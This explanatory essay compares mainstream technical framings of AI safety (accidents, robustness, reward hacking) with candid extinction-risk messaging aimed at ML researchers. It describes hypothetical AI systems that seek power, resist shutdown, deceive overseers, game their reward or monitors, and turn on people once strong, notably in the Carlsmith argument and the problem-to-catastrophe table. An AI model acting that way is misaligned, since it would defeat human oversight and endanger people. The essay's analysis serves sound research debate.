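# Mainstream technical framings versus candid extinction-risk messaging to machine learning researchers

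## Machine learning researchers, the catastrophic case, and two ways of presenting it

Machine learning (ML) is the branch of artificial intelligence in which engineers fit a system to data or a reward signal instead of writing its rules by hand. Some people work on the safety of these systems because they fear that advanced AI could kill everyone or permanently take control away from humanity. They disagree about how to present this concern to ML researchers, most of whom entered the field for other reasons. One approach, mainstream framing, presents AI safety as a set of problems ML already recognises, such as reliability, accident prevention and robustness, which is a system's ability to keep working under unusual, shifted or hostile inputs. "Accident" here means unintended and harmful behaviour that arises from poor design of an AI system, a sense that goes back to the 2016 paper "Concrete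 Problems in AI Safety". The other approach, candid messaging, is to say openly that one works on safety because of the risk of human extinction or permanent loss of control.

The choice emerged between 2014 and 2016, when the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* brought the extinction argument to a wide readership and "Concrete Problems" restated part of the worry in ML terms. In 2021 and 2022, people who wanted a larger safety field debated how to recruit ML researchers into it. In May 2023, several hundred researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that explicitly mentioned extinction. By 2025, some authors named the danger in their titles, as in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), while others kept studying closely related technical faults without mentioning it.

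### How ML researchers publish and pay for their work

ML researchers work in universities and companies, and many move between the two. They publish mainly at conferences. The best known general ones are the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) and the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), and all three have become very large. ICML (2026) counted 20,456 people attending in person this July, up from 2,429 in 2017, and accepted 6,552 of 24,661 submitted papers. ICLR (2026) accepted 5,355 of 19,525. NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) reports 5,290 papers accepted from 21,575 submissions, up from 9,467 submissions five years earlier. Each conference accepts roughly one paper in four, and a young researcher's prospects depend heavily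 on getting papers accepted.

Review is double-blind. The author rules of NeurIPS (2026) require authors to remove their names and acknowledgements and limit the main text to nine pages. Under the reviewing guidelines of NeurIPS (2026), reviewers judge quality, clarity, significance and originality, and ask whether theory or experiments support the claims. One type of submission, "Concept & Feasibility", may present ideas too large to validate in a single paper, but it still needs strong support and must meet a high standard.

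Peer review is noisy. In 2014 NeurIPS had two committees judge the same tenth of its submissions, and each rejected 57% of the papers that the other accepted. The 2025 chairs say that growth has forced them to rely on less experienced reviewers. Anonymity also matters to those involved. When an attacker scraped and released the identities of ICLR's authors and reviewers, reports of threats and attempted collusion followed immediately, and the chairs reset the scores. An author who wants to introduce an unfamiliar danger therefore has nine pages to convince strangers, some of them new to reviewing, and cannot rely on their own reputation.

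NeurIPS's *Call For Papers 2026* (2026) lists twenty-one topic headings, none for safety or alignment (the study of how to make AI systems act as people intend). The nearest is "Socio-technical aspects of AI". The 2021 call named AI safety, next to fairness and privacy. The 2026 list is open-ended, so safety papers remain welcome. Under the conference's ethics code, authors should also consider whether their technology could injure or kill people in foreseeable situations, but that test is easier to apply to a medical device than to a hypothetical superintelligence.

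Benchmarks and funding also shape what researchers work on before any paper exists. Researchers favor problems with benchmarks, which are shared tests with a numerical score, because a score lets strangers compare methods and lets a student show progress within a year. Problems without a score have trouble attracting anyone. Doctoral students also tend to work on whatever their advisers have grants for. In the United States, most academic grants come from government agencies, which have limited interest in alignment research, according to *The perils of AI safety's insularity* in Transformer, a publication about AI. Private donors who worry about existential risk fill much of the gap. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on what it calls transformative AI. It is also Transformer's main funder.

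Some money comes from governments elsewhere. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), for example, acknowledges grants from the Huxley Foundation and the UK AI Security Institute. NeurIPS reviewers would not see these acknowledgements, since authors leave them out of the submitted version, so reviewers learn what motivated an author only if the author says so in the text.

### The catastrophic case

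Catastrophic risk is the risk of harm on the scale of mass death or worse, with extinction as the extreme case. Existential risk, or x-risk, is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) separates extinction from irreversible civilisational collapse and from permanent disempowerment, in which people survive without meaningful control over their future. The second half of the x-risk definition matters because a death toll cannot measure disempowerment.

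The catastrophic case is the argument that advanced AI systems may pursue wrong goals, escape correction and cause an existential catastrophe. Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) breaks it into six claims, each conditional on the ones before. The first is that by 2070 it becomes possible and affordable to build systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power, such as research, strategy and persuasion, and that make plans with a reasonably accurate understanding of what they would gain from power over people. The second is that there are strong incentives to build such systems. The third is that giving them goals that stay safe is much harder than building ones that only look useful. The fourth is that some of the faulty systems seek power, because power helps with almost any goal and a system that people can switch off may never reach its own.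 The fifth is that this goes far enough to disempower humanity, and the sixth is that the disempowerment is an existential catastrophe. The argument doesn't require the systems to be malicious or conscious. Carlsmith put the chance of all six claims being true at about 5% at the time, and called the figure highly unstable.

Sceptics mostly attack the middle of the chain. Everyone in ML has seen a system exploit a badly written reward, but sceptics doubt the step from there to a system that seeks power over its makers. Philosophers also disagree about this step. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) cites one paper arguing that power-seeking can be probable in trained agents and another arguing that agents built on language models reduce the danger. Experiments have not ended the disagreement, partly because critics distrust the experimenters. One paper that Transformer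 quotes warns that researchers who already fear "rogue" AI may over-interpret what they see. Two readers can also both reason correctly and reach very different estimates. One who gives each of the six claims 80% arrives at about 26%, while one who gives each of them 50% arrives below 2%.

### What the worried want from the field

The first thing people who present the catastrophic case want from machine learning researchers is help with the research. If the case is right, somebody has to find training methods that work on real neural networks, and ML researchers are the people who know how to make neural networks do things. For close to a decade, a very small group did nearly all of this work.

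They also want alignment to have scientific legitimacy, meaning that it is accepted as serious work that researchers can publish, get funded and be hired for. David Krueger, a professor in Montreal, told Transformer that until recently most academics regarded alignment as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, compared the feeling to being suspicious of "someone who's trying to recruit you to their religion". Legitimacy also matters outside universities, because peer review and credentials are part of why the public trusts scientists. A warning from a computer science department carries more weight than the same warning from a forum of enthusiasts.

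The remaining reason is that ML researchers staff the companies that build the most capable systems, and their habits help determine what gets tested and published. A former OpenAI employee described to Transformer an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who combed papers for unflattering implications. A former OpenAI researcher said that claims about how good AI will be faced a much lower bar than claims about its downsides. The hope is that companies will find this unequal standard harder to maintain if enough technical staff treat severe risk as an ordinary engineering subject, but commercial pressure could easily prevent that.

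The picture of the field as hostile to safety work is now partly out of date. Saphra calls safety a "super, super hot topic" among students, and applications to MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers with alignment mentors, have risen about twentyfold in three years. Recruiters used to ask how to attract anyone, but now that applicants outnumber places, the harder problem is what those applicants believe the work is for.

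### One project, two abstracts

Reinforcement learning trains an agent, a program that acts in some environment, by giving it a numerical reward and letting it find behaviour that increases that reward. Designers can rarely write down exactly what they want, so they use a proxy. ML researchers call it reward hacking when the agent scores well on the proxy but badly on the real aim.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, study the problem partly in a traffic simulator, where a few autonomous cars help to regulate a stream of human drivers. The real aim is to shorten everyone's commute and the proxy is average speed. So long as people drive as they usually do, the two go together. An agent that pushes hard enough on average speed may break the link, for instance if holding a few cars back lets the rest go faster. To make this exact, take a base policy $\pi_{\text{base}}$,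 meaning the ordinary behaviour the designer had in mind. The proxy $\tilde{R}$ is $r$-correlated with the true reward $R$ if, averaged over the situations and actions that the base policy produces,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\mu_{\pi_{\text{base}}}}\left[\frac{\tilde{R}-J(\pi_{\text{base}},\tilde{R})}{\sigma_{\tilde{R}}}\cdot\frac{R-J(\pi_{\text{base}},R)}{\sigma_{R}}\right]=r>0,$$

where $J(\pi,R)$ is the normalised long-run reward that policy $\pi$ earns and $\sigma$ is a standard deviation. An agent that optimises $\tilde{R}$ and ends with policy $\pi$ has hacked its reward if $J(\pi,R)<J(\pi_{\text{base}},R)$. In words: by the true measure, everyone would have been better off had it never optimised at all. The remedy is a penalty that grows as the agent strays from the situations and actions typical of the base policy. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that the penalised objective guarantees a lower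 bound on improvement in true reward, and they test it on traffic, pandemic control, blood glucose and the training of chatbots on human ratings.

Their abstract is a clear example of mainstream framing. It opens with the difficulty of specifying complex objectives and describes the harm as a policy that "performs poorly with respect to the unspecified true reward". Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, extend the work by training the agent against the worst reward function consistent with the known correlation. They describe the benefits as robustness, stability and transparency.

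A candid abstract for the traffic-and-glucose project, invented here for contrast and in no way the view of its authors, could run like this:

> Agents that maximise a measured reward often learn to raise the measurement instead of doing what their designers want. Today the result is a poor traffic controller. A system able to plan around its overseers could, through the same fault, take control of the measurement and disable the people who might correct it, possibly causing human extinction. We study a penalty that keeps an agent near behaviour already known to be acceptable, and test it in four present-day settings as a step towards methods that might work for these more capable systems.

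The theorem and the experiments are identical. What changes is this:

| | Mainstream abstract | Candid abstract |
|---|---|---|
| Stated motive | Designers cannot specify complex objectives precisely | A more capable system with the same fault could end human control |
| Scale of harm | Poor performance on the true aim | Extinction or permanent loss of control |
| Time horizon | Present systems | Future systems, with present ones as test beds |

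A reviewer can check every sentence of the mainstream abstract against the paper. The candid abstract contains a claim about extinction that four experiments on present-day tasks cannot test, so its author has to argue for it, cite someone who has, or remove it. Vocabulary alone does not reliably distinguish the two kinds of abstract. Both real papers use the word "catastrophic" in their introductions, in reference to self-driving cars.

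The motive can also change which weakness of a method looks serious. Liu and colleagues prove a guarantee that covers only policies that keep to situations and actions the reference policy also reaches, and outside those the worst-case reward can be arbitrarily bad. A traffic engineer can probably tolerate that limit. Someone who accepts the catastrophic case would see it as almost the whole problem, because a system that outwits its overseers would do so by doing something no reference policy ever did.

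### Three questions that people run together

People arguing about the two presentations tend to shift between three separate questions: whether a framing matches what the speaker believes, whether it persuades, and whether it produces useful research.

Whether a framing reflects its author's beliefs depends on the author. For a researcher who cares about traffic, the mainstream abstract does. If the author privately has extinction in mind, every sentence may still be accurate, but critics see a risk of bait-and-switch, which means attracting someone with one thing while intending to move them to another that they might have declined if told. A related charge is motte-and-bailey, which means defending an easy claim when challenged and advancing a harder one under the same name the rest of the time. An advocate fits this description if they retreat to "we only want reliable systems" whenever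 a colleague objects, then go back to recruiting people to prevent extinction under the heading of safety.

Whether a framing persuades can be tested empirically only after someone decides what it should persuade the audience of. Convincing researchers that reward hacking is a legitimate research topic is much easier than conversion, which means moving a researcher from a safety-adjacent interest to treating catastrophic risk as a priority. A student could spend five years on the penalty method and publish the work well without ever believing that AI threatens anyone's survival.

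The standard worry about mainstream framing's effect on research is dilution, in which a field's label spreads to work that does not serve the field's original purpose. Safetywashing is presenting work as safety progress when it does little for safety, whether or not anyone intends to mislead. Another concern is the capabilities externality, the degree to which safety research makes AI systems more capable in general. For example, a chatbot that stops gaming its human raters is safer in one respect but also a better product, and if the product gain is large, the work may hasten the arrival of the systems the researcher fears. Candid messaging does not rule out these problems, because a person can believe every step of the catastrophic case and still choose a useless experiment.

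People often use evidence on one of these questions to answer another. For example, a survey might find that ML researchers respond far better to talk of robustness than to talk of extinction. That would be useful evidence about how to persuade them, but it wouldn't show whether a recruiter had been honest with them, or whether anything they later built would restrain a system that resisted restraint.

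## Presenting safety as accidents, robustness and reliability

Much of the vocabulary of mainstream framing comes from a paper that six researchers at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley released in June 2016. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, use "accident" for unintended harm that comes from the poor design of an AI system, and they sort accidents by where the design went wrong. Sometimes the designer writes down the wrong objective, and then even a system that learned perfectly from unlimited data would do harm. Sometimes the designer would recognise good behaviour but can't afford to check for it often. And sometimes the objective is fine, but the system does damage while it is still learning, or has learned from data unlike the world it now works in. From these causes they draw five research problems, and they illustrate each with an imaginary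 robot that cleans offices:

- Negative side effects: the robot knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way.
- Reward hacking: its reward depends on seeing no mess, so it switches off its own vision.
- Scalable oversight: it should throw out sweet wrappers and keep lost phones, but it can only rarely ask people what belongs to them.
- Safe exploration: it may experiment with mopping, but it must not try a wet mop in an electrical socket.
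- Distributional shift: cleaning methods that suited a factory floor do harm in an office.

These problems look easy until someone tries to solve one. Suppose the designer penalises the robot for changing its surroundings. If the penalty is the distance $d(s_i,s_0)$ between the present state of the room and its initial state, the robot will also try to stop everyone else from changing anything. The designer could instead compare the outcome with what would have happened had the robot stood still, but standing still isn't always harmless, for instance halfway through carrying a heavy box. A third option is to penalise the robot's potential influence. One existing measure of influence, called empowerment, is

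$$\max_{p(a)} I(A;S'),$$

where $A$ stands for the agent's possible future actions, $S'$ for the state they lead to, $p(a)$ for a way of choosing among the actions, and $I$ for mutual information, the number of bits that one reveals about the other. Amodei and colleagues explain why this doesn't quite work. A button that cuts off electricity to a million houses counts as a single bit, because the robot can only press it or not press it. Meanwhile a bystander who writes down everything the robot does gives it a very high score for almost no impact. Someone who feared that an AI system would seize power would want much the same thing, a measure of how much an agent could do to the world. Here its purpose is to keep a robot from carrying a bucket of water into a room full of electronics.

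Amodei and colleagues mention superintelligence early in the paper, cite Bostrom's book, and set the subject aside. They write that one "need not invoke these extreme scenarios to productively discuss accidents", and that invoking them can lead to imprecise speculation. This is a claim about useful discussion and doesn't address how likely the extreme scenarios are. Later they contrast their work with that of a "futurist community" that studies superintelligence more philosophically, and they describe their own problems as relevant to risks "both short- and long-term". In their conclusion they call the risk of larger accidents harder to gauge but worth preparing for. In the public announcement, *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, Olah (2016) more bluntly called the five problems "minor issues today, but important to address for future systems".

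"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) includes parts of the argument for extinction risk as technical remarks. An agent may have an incentive to coerce or harm a person whose approval determines its reward. A sufficiently capable agent might notice a "trip wire", a weakness that designers plant to catch cheating, and avoid it while misbehaving elsewhere. Amodei and colleagues also write that researchers should make sure an agent doesn't block a human who wants to switch it off. Readers who already knew the argument for extinction risk would recognise all three points, but the paper doesn't assemble them into that argument.

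### One scale from a car crash to a superintelligence

The 2016 paper gave researchers a vocabulary, and Sharkey (2017), in *An intervention to shape policy dialogue, communication, and AI research norms*, urged everyone who worried about AI to use it. Sharkey objected to the phrase "AI risk" because people used it for any single danger from AI, for the total amount of danger, and, loosely, for a catastrophic accident in particular. A researcher who cared about biased algorithms but doubted the superintelligence story could therefore dismiss "AI risk" while agreeing with people who worried about AI on most actual risks.

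The term "AI accidents" was supposed to put AI failures of every size on one scale. It covers a car that crashes because its algorithm failed and a household robot that hears "cook something for dinner" and cooks the cat. It also covers the 2010 Flash Crash, in which automated trading programs wiped out about a trillion dollars of share value within minutes, and the paperclip maximiser, a hypothetical superintelligence that ruins the world because its objective is to make paperclips. Sharkey sets no upper limit on severity. Sceptics and people worried about AI would then agree that accidents happen and need preventing, and would disagree only about the most severe ones. Newcomers could reach the idea of a misaligned superintelligence by small, believable steps. Government departments would consider large accidents by default, so nobody would have to risk ridicule by raising them.

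The scale is weak because it orders accidents by size, whereas Amodei and colleagues sort them by cause. A self-driving car may crash because the road differed from its training data, while the paperclip maximiser does harm because it pursues the wrong objective very well. Agreeing that cars crash gives a sceptic little reason to expect the second kind of failure. Many sceptics reject the step from a badly written reward to power-seeking, rather than simply discounting large accidents. Treating present and future systems as one continuous series raises a related problem. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), general-purpose AI systems amplify existing risks but also introduce qualitatively new ones, and most AI-specific risk standards predate such systems.

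Sharkey offered no evidence that the new wording would persuade anyone. One reader suggested testing both phrases in the next survey of AI researchers. Others warned that the wording could become a motte-and-bailey, or that departments could relabel ordinary work to fit it, as had happened with nanotechnology. A later forum post, *Proposal*, makes the case again through an invented conversation in which a listener moves from car crashes to laboratory accidents to nuclear tests. Even this invented listener ends up only about 30% likely to look into the subject further.

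### The 2021 roadmap and its restatement

John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt, two of the six authors from 2016, helped to write a successor, *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021). It divides the subject into robustness, monitoring, alignment and systemic safety. Monitoring means detecting misuse, unexpected behaviour and hidden functions. Systemic safety means using ML to reduce dangers in a system's surroundings, such as cyberattacks or poor decisions by political leaders. As *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) points out, the 2016 list falls mainly under robustness and alignment, so monitoring and systemic safety widen the scope.

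The introduction's reasons for urgency come from engineering. About 75% of the decisions that matter most for a system's safety come early in its development. Boeing cut corners on the 737 MAX to keep up with competitors, and 346 people died in two crashes. The paper cites Chernobyl and the Challenger disaster as accidents that leave everyone worse off. The conclusion compares ML with civil engineering, where people ask for "bridges" and assume they will be safe.

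Hendrycks and colleagues do discuss long-term risk. They define ML safety research as work that should help people benefit from ML, with particular attention to "long-term and long-tail risks", the latter being rare but extreme events. They write that advanced agents may learn to deceive people because deception helps to win human approval, and that agents capable of planning could be good at hiding it. They compare this with Volkswagen designing cars to evade emissions monitors, and with digital organisms that evolved to "play dead" when they detected monitoring. They also name self-preservation and power-seeking as goals that can emerge unintentionally, but the remark on power-seeking is a single sentence near the end of the alignment section. They cite a 2020 paper by Andrew Critch and David Krueger with "Human Existential Safety" in its title, and describe it as a commentary on research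 directions that covers cases with multiple stakeholders.

Hendrycks and colleagues are much more open in the appendix. One table lists twelve research problems against four types of risk, and all twelve have a tick under "Future Risks". Another rates each problem's importance from one to three dots. One dot means that progress on the problem reduces the risk of catastrophes, two that it directly reduces risks from "potential permanent catastrophes", and three that it does so for "more plausible" ones. Seven problems have two dots and five have three. So they justified every problem partly by its effect on permanent catastrophe, which is close to the definition of existential risk, but the abstract refers only to "hazards".

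This framing was deliberate. Dan Hendrycks explained in the Alignment Newsletter in October 2021 that the paper was for the ML research community. To avoid alienating that community, Hendrycks and his co-authors left out phrases such as "AGI" (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people across most kinds of thinking). They kept existential risks implicit, hinted at them, or wrote "permanent catastrophe". They also changed how they explained some technical ideas. For example, people who study alignment worry that training may produce a model with goals different from the ones its designers trained it on. The 2021 paper introduces this idea through systems theory, with the maxim that "intrasystem goals come first", because Hendrycks and his co-authors expected that explanation to convince more readers.

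The following year, Woodside and Hendrycks (2022) covered many of the same areas for people who already cared about extinction in *Open problems in AI X-Risk*, the fifth post in a series called "Pragmatic AI Safety". They say that much of the 2021 paper's academic audience "would not have been receptive to a full discussion of existential risk". Power-seeking, which had one sentence in 2021, now opens the list under the name "power-averseness", with a warning that misaligned models "could permanently disempower humanity". The 2021 case for adversarial robustness, which means resistance to deliberate attack, begins with altered malware that slips past a detector and mentions AI systems that exploit a flawed measure of human values five pages later. The 2022 case begins with those AI systems, and the importance rating rises from two dots to three. Anomaly detection, previously a tool to warn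 human operators, could now become an "AI watchdog" for rogue systems.

The two texts are consistent, and most of the technical content of the second is already in the first. They differ in what they present first and how much effort a reader needs to find the rest. The later *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) was more candid still and proposed that researchers attach "x-risk sheets" to their papers.

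### Talking about software instead

Another proposal from 2022 is to drop the language of intelligence, treat AI models as software products and ask about their integrity. Its premise is that arguments about AI risk fail partly because they sound disreputable. Talk of superintelligent entities escaping from boxes sounds like science fiction, and a researcher who repeats it may lose status. Most people would agree, however, that it is madness to let software run critical infrastructure if nobody has audited its code or can fix its bugs. This framing leads naturally to interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a trained model, and to caution about where companies deploy such models.

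The proposal has an acknowledged gap, because ordinary concern about software quality applies to products that customers use and doesn't obviously cover a company's internal experiments with a very large model, where some of the worst scenarios begin. The suggested remedy is to first make the software argument respectable, then extend it to "glitches" that affect the wider world, and only later describe models that behave like agents.

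The "bug" framing describes ML less accurately than "accidents" does. One reader objected that "bug" implies that people know what they want the system to do and only need to program it more carefully. Hendrycks and colleagues had already explained that ordinary software practice is not enough, because nobody writes an ML model's rules by hand, its behaviour comes from weights that people can't read, and a short patch can't make it free of errors. The comparison with software bugs supports the demand that somebody inspect a system before relying on it, but it doesn't explain well why inspection is so hard.

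### Each problem and its catastrophic counterpart

Hendrycks's commentary gives the existential risk behind each of the 2021 problems. The 2022 post adds common criticisms of each area, which help show where the connection is weak. Neither source covers scalable oversight or safe exploration as the 2016 paper posed them, so their counterparts here are inferences. An ordinary harm and its catastrophic counterpart are closely connected if the same fault causes both, because a remedy for the ordinary case then has some chance of working in the catastrophic one.

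| Mainstream problem | Ordinary case | Catastrophic counterpart | Pairing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking, or proxy gaming | A boat-racing agent scores points by crashing into other boats instead of finishing | A powerful system exploits errors in its measure of human values | Tight |
| Honest outputs | A language model gives a fluent but invented explanation | A system hides its plans until people can no longer stop it | Tight |
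| Adversarial robustness | Altered malware slips past a detector | One AI system exploits flaws in another that scores or monitors it | Tight in principle, loose in most research |
| Hidden functions | A face-recognition lock opens for anyone who wears a certain piece of jewellery | A system behaves well until it can safely turn on its overseers | Partial |
| Side effects | A robot breaks a vase | A system gains power or resists shutdown on the way to its goal | Partial |
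| Distributional shift and rare events | A car misreads a stop sign on someone's shirt | A powerful system in a new situation competently pursues the wrong goal | Partial |
| Scalable oversight | A robot can seldom ask about lost property | People cannot judge the work of systems more capable than they are | Partial |
| Learning and clarifying values | A platform maximises clicks and leaves its users worse off | Powerful systems make mistaken values permanent | Partial |
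| Anomaly detection | A monitor warns an operator about an unusual input | A monitor warns of a rogue system or an engineered pathogen | Loose |
| Safe exploration | A robot puts a wet mop in a socket | One trial does irreversible harm to everyone | Loose |
| Cybersecurity | An intruder breaks into a network | Someone steals or hijacks a dangerous model, or cyberattacks lead to war | Loose |
| Forecasting for leaders | A government misjudges an epidemic | A leader makes a rash decision in a crisis | Loose |

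Reward hacking is the clearest match. The formal definition from the traffic example applies equally to a traffic controller and a superintelligence, because it compares true reward before and after optimisation, regardless of the scale of the harm. Stronger optimisation also makes the fault worse in both cases. Honesty is nearly as close a match, because a treacherous turn depends on deceiving people: the system cooperates while it is weak and rebels once it is strong. However, Woodside and Hendrycks report the criticism that experiments at the time goaded models into lying in contrived settings.

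Adversarial robustness is an example of research that only partly fits a good argument for doing it. Suppose one network scores outcomes and another is trained to maximise the score. The second is rewarded, as an attacker would be, for finding inputs that the first scores wrongly. Most robustness research, however, allows the attacker only small changes to an image, from $x$ to $x+\delta$ with $\|\delta\|_p\le\epsilon$. A system that games its own score need not stay within that limit. Hendrycks and colleagues ask researchers to study visible and unforeseen attacks as well.

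The problems in the middle of the table share a structure with their catastrophic versions but differ in some important respect. To study hidden functions, researchers usually plant a backdoor, a secret trigger for bad behaviour, and test whether a detector finds it. A treacherous turn could come from a disposition that nobody planted and that looks quite different inside the model. For scalable oversight, Amodei and colleagues assume that a careful human evaluation would be correct but is too expensive to repeat. In the catastrophic version, the evaluator might be fooled however long they looked, so better ways to ration their time wouldn't help much.

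Safe exploration is only loosely connected to extinction risk, because it mostly concerns systems that can't predict what an action will do, while the catastrophic case mostly concerns systems that can predict this very well. Critics of anomaly detection say that an alarm about a rogue system may come too late. Cybersecurity could be linked to extinction directly, through the theft of a dangerous model, or through a longer chain that runs from cyberattacks to political turbulence, war and the development of new weapons. Each step in the longer chain is plausible, but a person could value better malware detection without accepting any of them.

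### Whether "accident" is the right word

The sharpest objection to Sharkey's proposal came from a commenter who argued that an accident is a departure from a system's normal behaviour, whereas the feared failure is a system working normally and thoroughly carrying out a disastrous specification. On this view, "accident" misdescribes the most important part of the danger because it suggests a one-off mishap that better programming could fix.

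Sharkey replied that the 2016 definition refers to "poor design", and that a system without bugs can still be poorly designed. This is correct as a matter of definition. The first cause of accidents that Amodei and colleagues list is a wrong objective that leads to harm even under perfect learning, which is the commenter's case. They also write that a flaw in the reward is not a bug from the agent's point of view. But the commenter's complaint was that the word "accident" gives listeners the wrong picture however it is defined, and no definition could settle that. An ML researcher who knows the 2016 paper will probably count wrong objectives as accidents, but a newcomer, whom Sharkey particularly wanted to reach, may well think of a robot that bumps into something.

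Not everyone hears the word "accident" the same way, though. David Krueger, in *Why I hate the “accident vs. misuse” AI x-risk dichotomy*, complains that it makes an obvious, neglected danger sound unpredictable. A commenter replied that industrial accidents usually are obvious risks that nobody dealt with, and that people familiar with industry would understand the word that way. Each seems to be right about a different audience.

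Krueger also objects that most existential risk from AI is "structural", like climate change. Companies race each other, teams talk themselves into cutting corners, and the harm results from the situation as much as from any one design. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, likewise argues that some dangers fit neither "accident" nor "misuse", such as the danger that AI could destabilise nuclear deterrence. Such cases are hard to describe as accidents because the accident framing attributes harm to a fault in a designer's work.

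Some of the people who fear catastrophe have since narrowed the meaning of "accident". *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) sorts the dangers into four categories. The Center for AI Safety's web summary of the same scheme, *AI Risk*, puts "catastrophic accidents" under the failings of organisations and gives systems that resist shutdown and seek power a separate heading, "rogue AIs". Sharkey's scale had the paperclip maximiser at the top of "accidents", but in the newer scheme it would belong under "rogue AIs". A person who uses "accident" for loss of control can therefore now expect to be misunderstood, even by colleagues who share the fear.

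### Incidents that the vocabulary misses

Raji and Dobbe (2024), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, criticize the 2016 vocabulary from the opposite side, finding the list too narrow to explain harm that has already happened. They match three of the five problems with real cases and examine what went wrong in each.

Safe exploration seems to fit self-driving cars, whose makers collect training data on public roads. In March 2018, one of Uber's test cars struck and killed a woman in Arizona. Its software had failed to identify her as she crossed away from a crosswalk, and the operator was looking at a phone. Uber's managers could review operators' behavior but rarely did. Official investigators attributed the crash to an "inadequate safety culture." In a fatal Tesla crash two years earlier, the driver could have overridden the system but had come to rely on it too much. Both cars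 had a safety mechanism of the kind researchers recommend, but people failed to use it.

Raji and Dobbe's example of side effects is Netflix, which exposed private viewing records in a contest to improve its recommendations and then faced a class action. Subscribers bore the harm while the company benefited, and Raji and Dobbe argue that firms sometimes accept such harms knowingly. Their example for scalable oversight is a cancer adviser that IBM built for a Houston hospital, which spent $62 million on it over five years. Privacy law kept the system away from patient records, so it learned from guidelines and journal articles. Results from just 55 patients, four of them with lung cancer, led doctors to revise their treatment of that disease, but the system could not adapt to so few cases. The project ended without any doctor trusting the tool enough to use it on patients.

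Raji and Dobbe conclude that safety research should pay attention to errors in everyday engineering, test its categories against real cases, and consult the people a system affects as well as those who design it. Their short workshop paper can't show how often the 2016 headings fail, because they chose each incident to fit one of them. But the findings on the two crashes come from official investigations, and suggest that a better reward function or off-switch would have solved only part of the problem. Hendrycks and colleagues address some of these concerns when they discuss human operators and organisations with good safety records. However, what they call systemic safety consists of cybersecurity and better forecasting, and gives subscribers or patients no say.

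Raji and Dobbe want more attention to present harms and Krueger wants more attention to extinction, but they all object that the framing places the danger in a designer's mistake and overlooks the companies and pressures around the designer. Their objection also complicates Sharkey's hope that people could reason from small accidents to large ones. Someone who imagines the Uber crash on a larger scale pictures a careless company that ignores its own safeguards. That may be a real route to catastrophe, but it is different from the one in which a flawless optimiser has the wrong goal.

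## The argument that mainstream framings earn legitimacy

People who fear extinction have had a practical reason to describe the danger as a design fault, whatever that description leaves out. They expected it to earn the subject legitimacy among ML researchers. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. Researchers who speak of extinction lose standing among their colleagues.
2. Respectable problem statements avoid that loss and attract able people.
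3. The standing that these problems gain carries over to catastrophic risk.
4. Candid messaging could not have won the same standing as cheaply.

If the legitimacy earned through mainstream framings does not carry over to concerns about extinction risk, those framings will produce a flourishing literature on robustness and little else. The claim about how candid messaging would have fared is counterfactual, so the evidence for it is indirect at best.

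### What it costs to speak of extinction

In their 2022 series "Pragmatic AI Safety", Hendrycks and Woodside wrote that "safety" and "value alignment" were "generally toxic words" in the ML field, and that researchers often derided talk of superintelligence as science fiction. They thought this was partly because earlier AI booms had ended in disappointment, which made it embarrassing to talk about AGI at all. They also blamed safety researchers, who were hard to like because they complained a lot and had produced few good papers. Hendrycks went through the NeurIPS 2021 papers by hand and classed about 2% of them as safety-related.

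That count shows how little safety work the conference published, but not why. A shortage of benchmarks or grants could produce the same figure even if safety work harmed no one's reputation. The remarks about attitudes rest mainly on Hendrycks's personal experience, as the account acknowledges. One reader objected that they seemed to conflict with a 2016 survey in which AI researchers had looked more sympathetic. Woodside replied that researchers can agree that an argument identifies an important problem without thinking that people should work on it now. More than 60% of the researchers in the 2016 survey had rated the problem a low concern at present. Woodside added that surveys don't always capture how people feel about a research area or the researchers in it. This seems right, and it makes the premise hard to test with a questionnaire, because a professor may privately give extinction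 a 5% chance and still dislike hearing a job candidate bring it up.

Krueger's and Saphra's remarks to Transformer about fringe ideas and religious recruiters agree with the 2022 account. But some of what academics disliked had little to do with extinction. Krueger wrote on LessWrong, the forum where much alignment research first appears, that some claims popular there make established academics think its users are at the peak of "mount stupid", where confidence is high and knowledge is low. Researchers in natural language processing complain that newcomers to interpretability ignore the mainstream venues and reinvent existing methods. Krueger also collected the reasons that safety researchers outside universities give for not publishing in those venues: they already work with everyone they want to talk to, they don't know how to write ML papers, and nobody wants to write them.

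If insularity caused much of the suspicion, then a candid researcher with good NeurIPS papers would have faced less of it than the premise implies, and a tactful researcher who only posted on forums would still have faced some. Krueger's career is a mild counterexample to the premise. He co-wrote a 2020 paper with "Human Existential Safety" in the title and is a professor today, though nobody can say whether, or how much, the paper hurt his career.

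By September 2026, speaking openly about extinction risk had become much less damaging for some people. Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic that month and wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Others then spoke up under their own names. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) lists several estimates. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%, and Geoffrey Irving, formerly of DeepMind and OpenAI, put the chance of extinction at about 50% without giving a date. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, didn't give a number but called racing ahead at all costs "absurd", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

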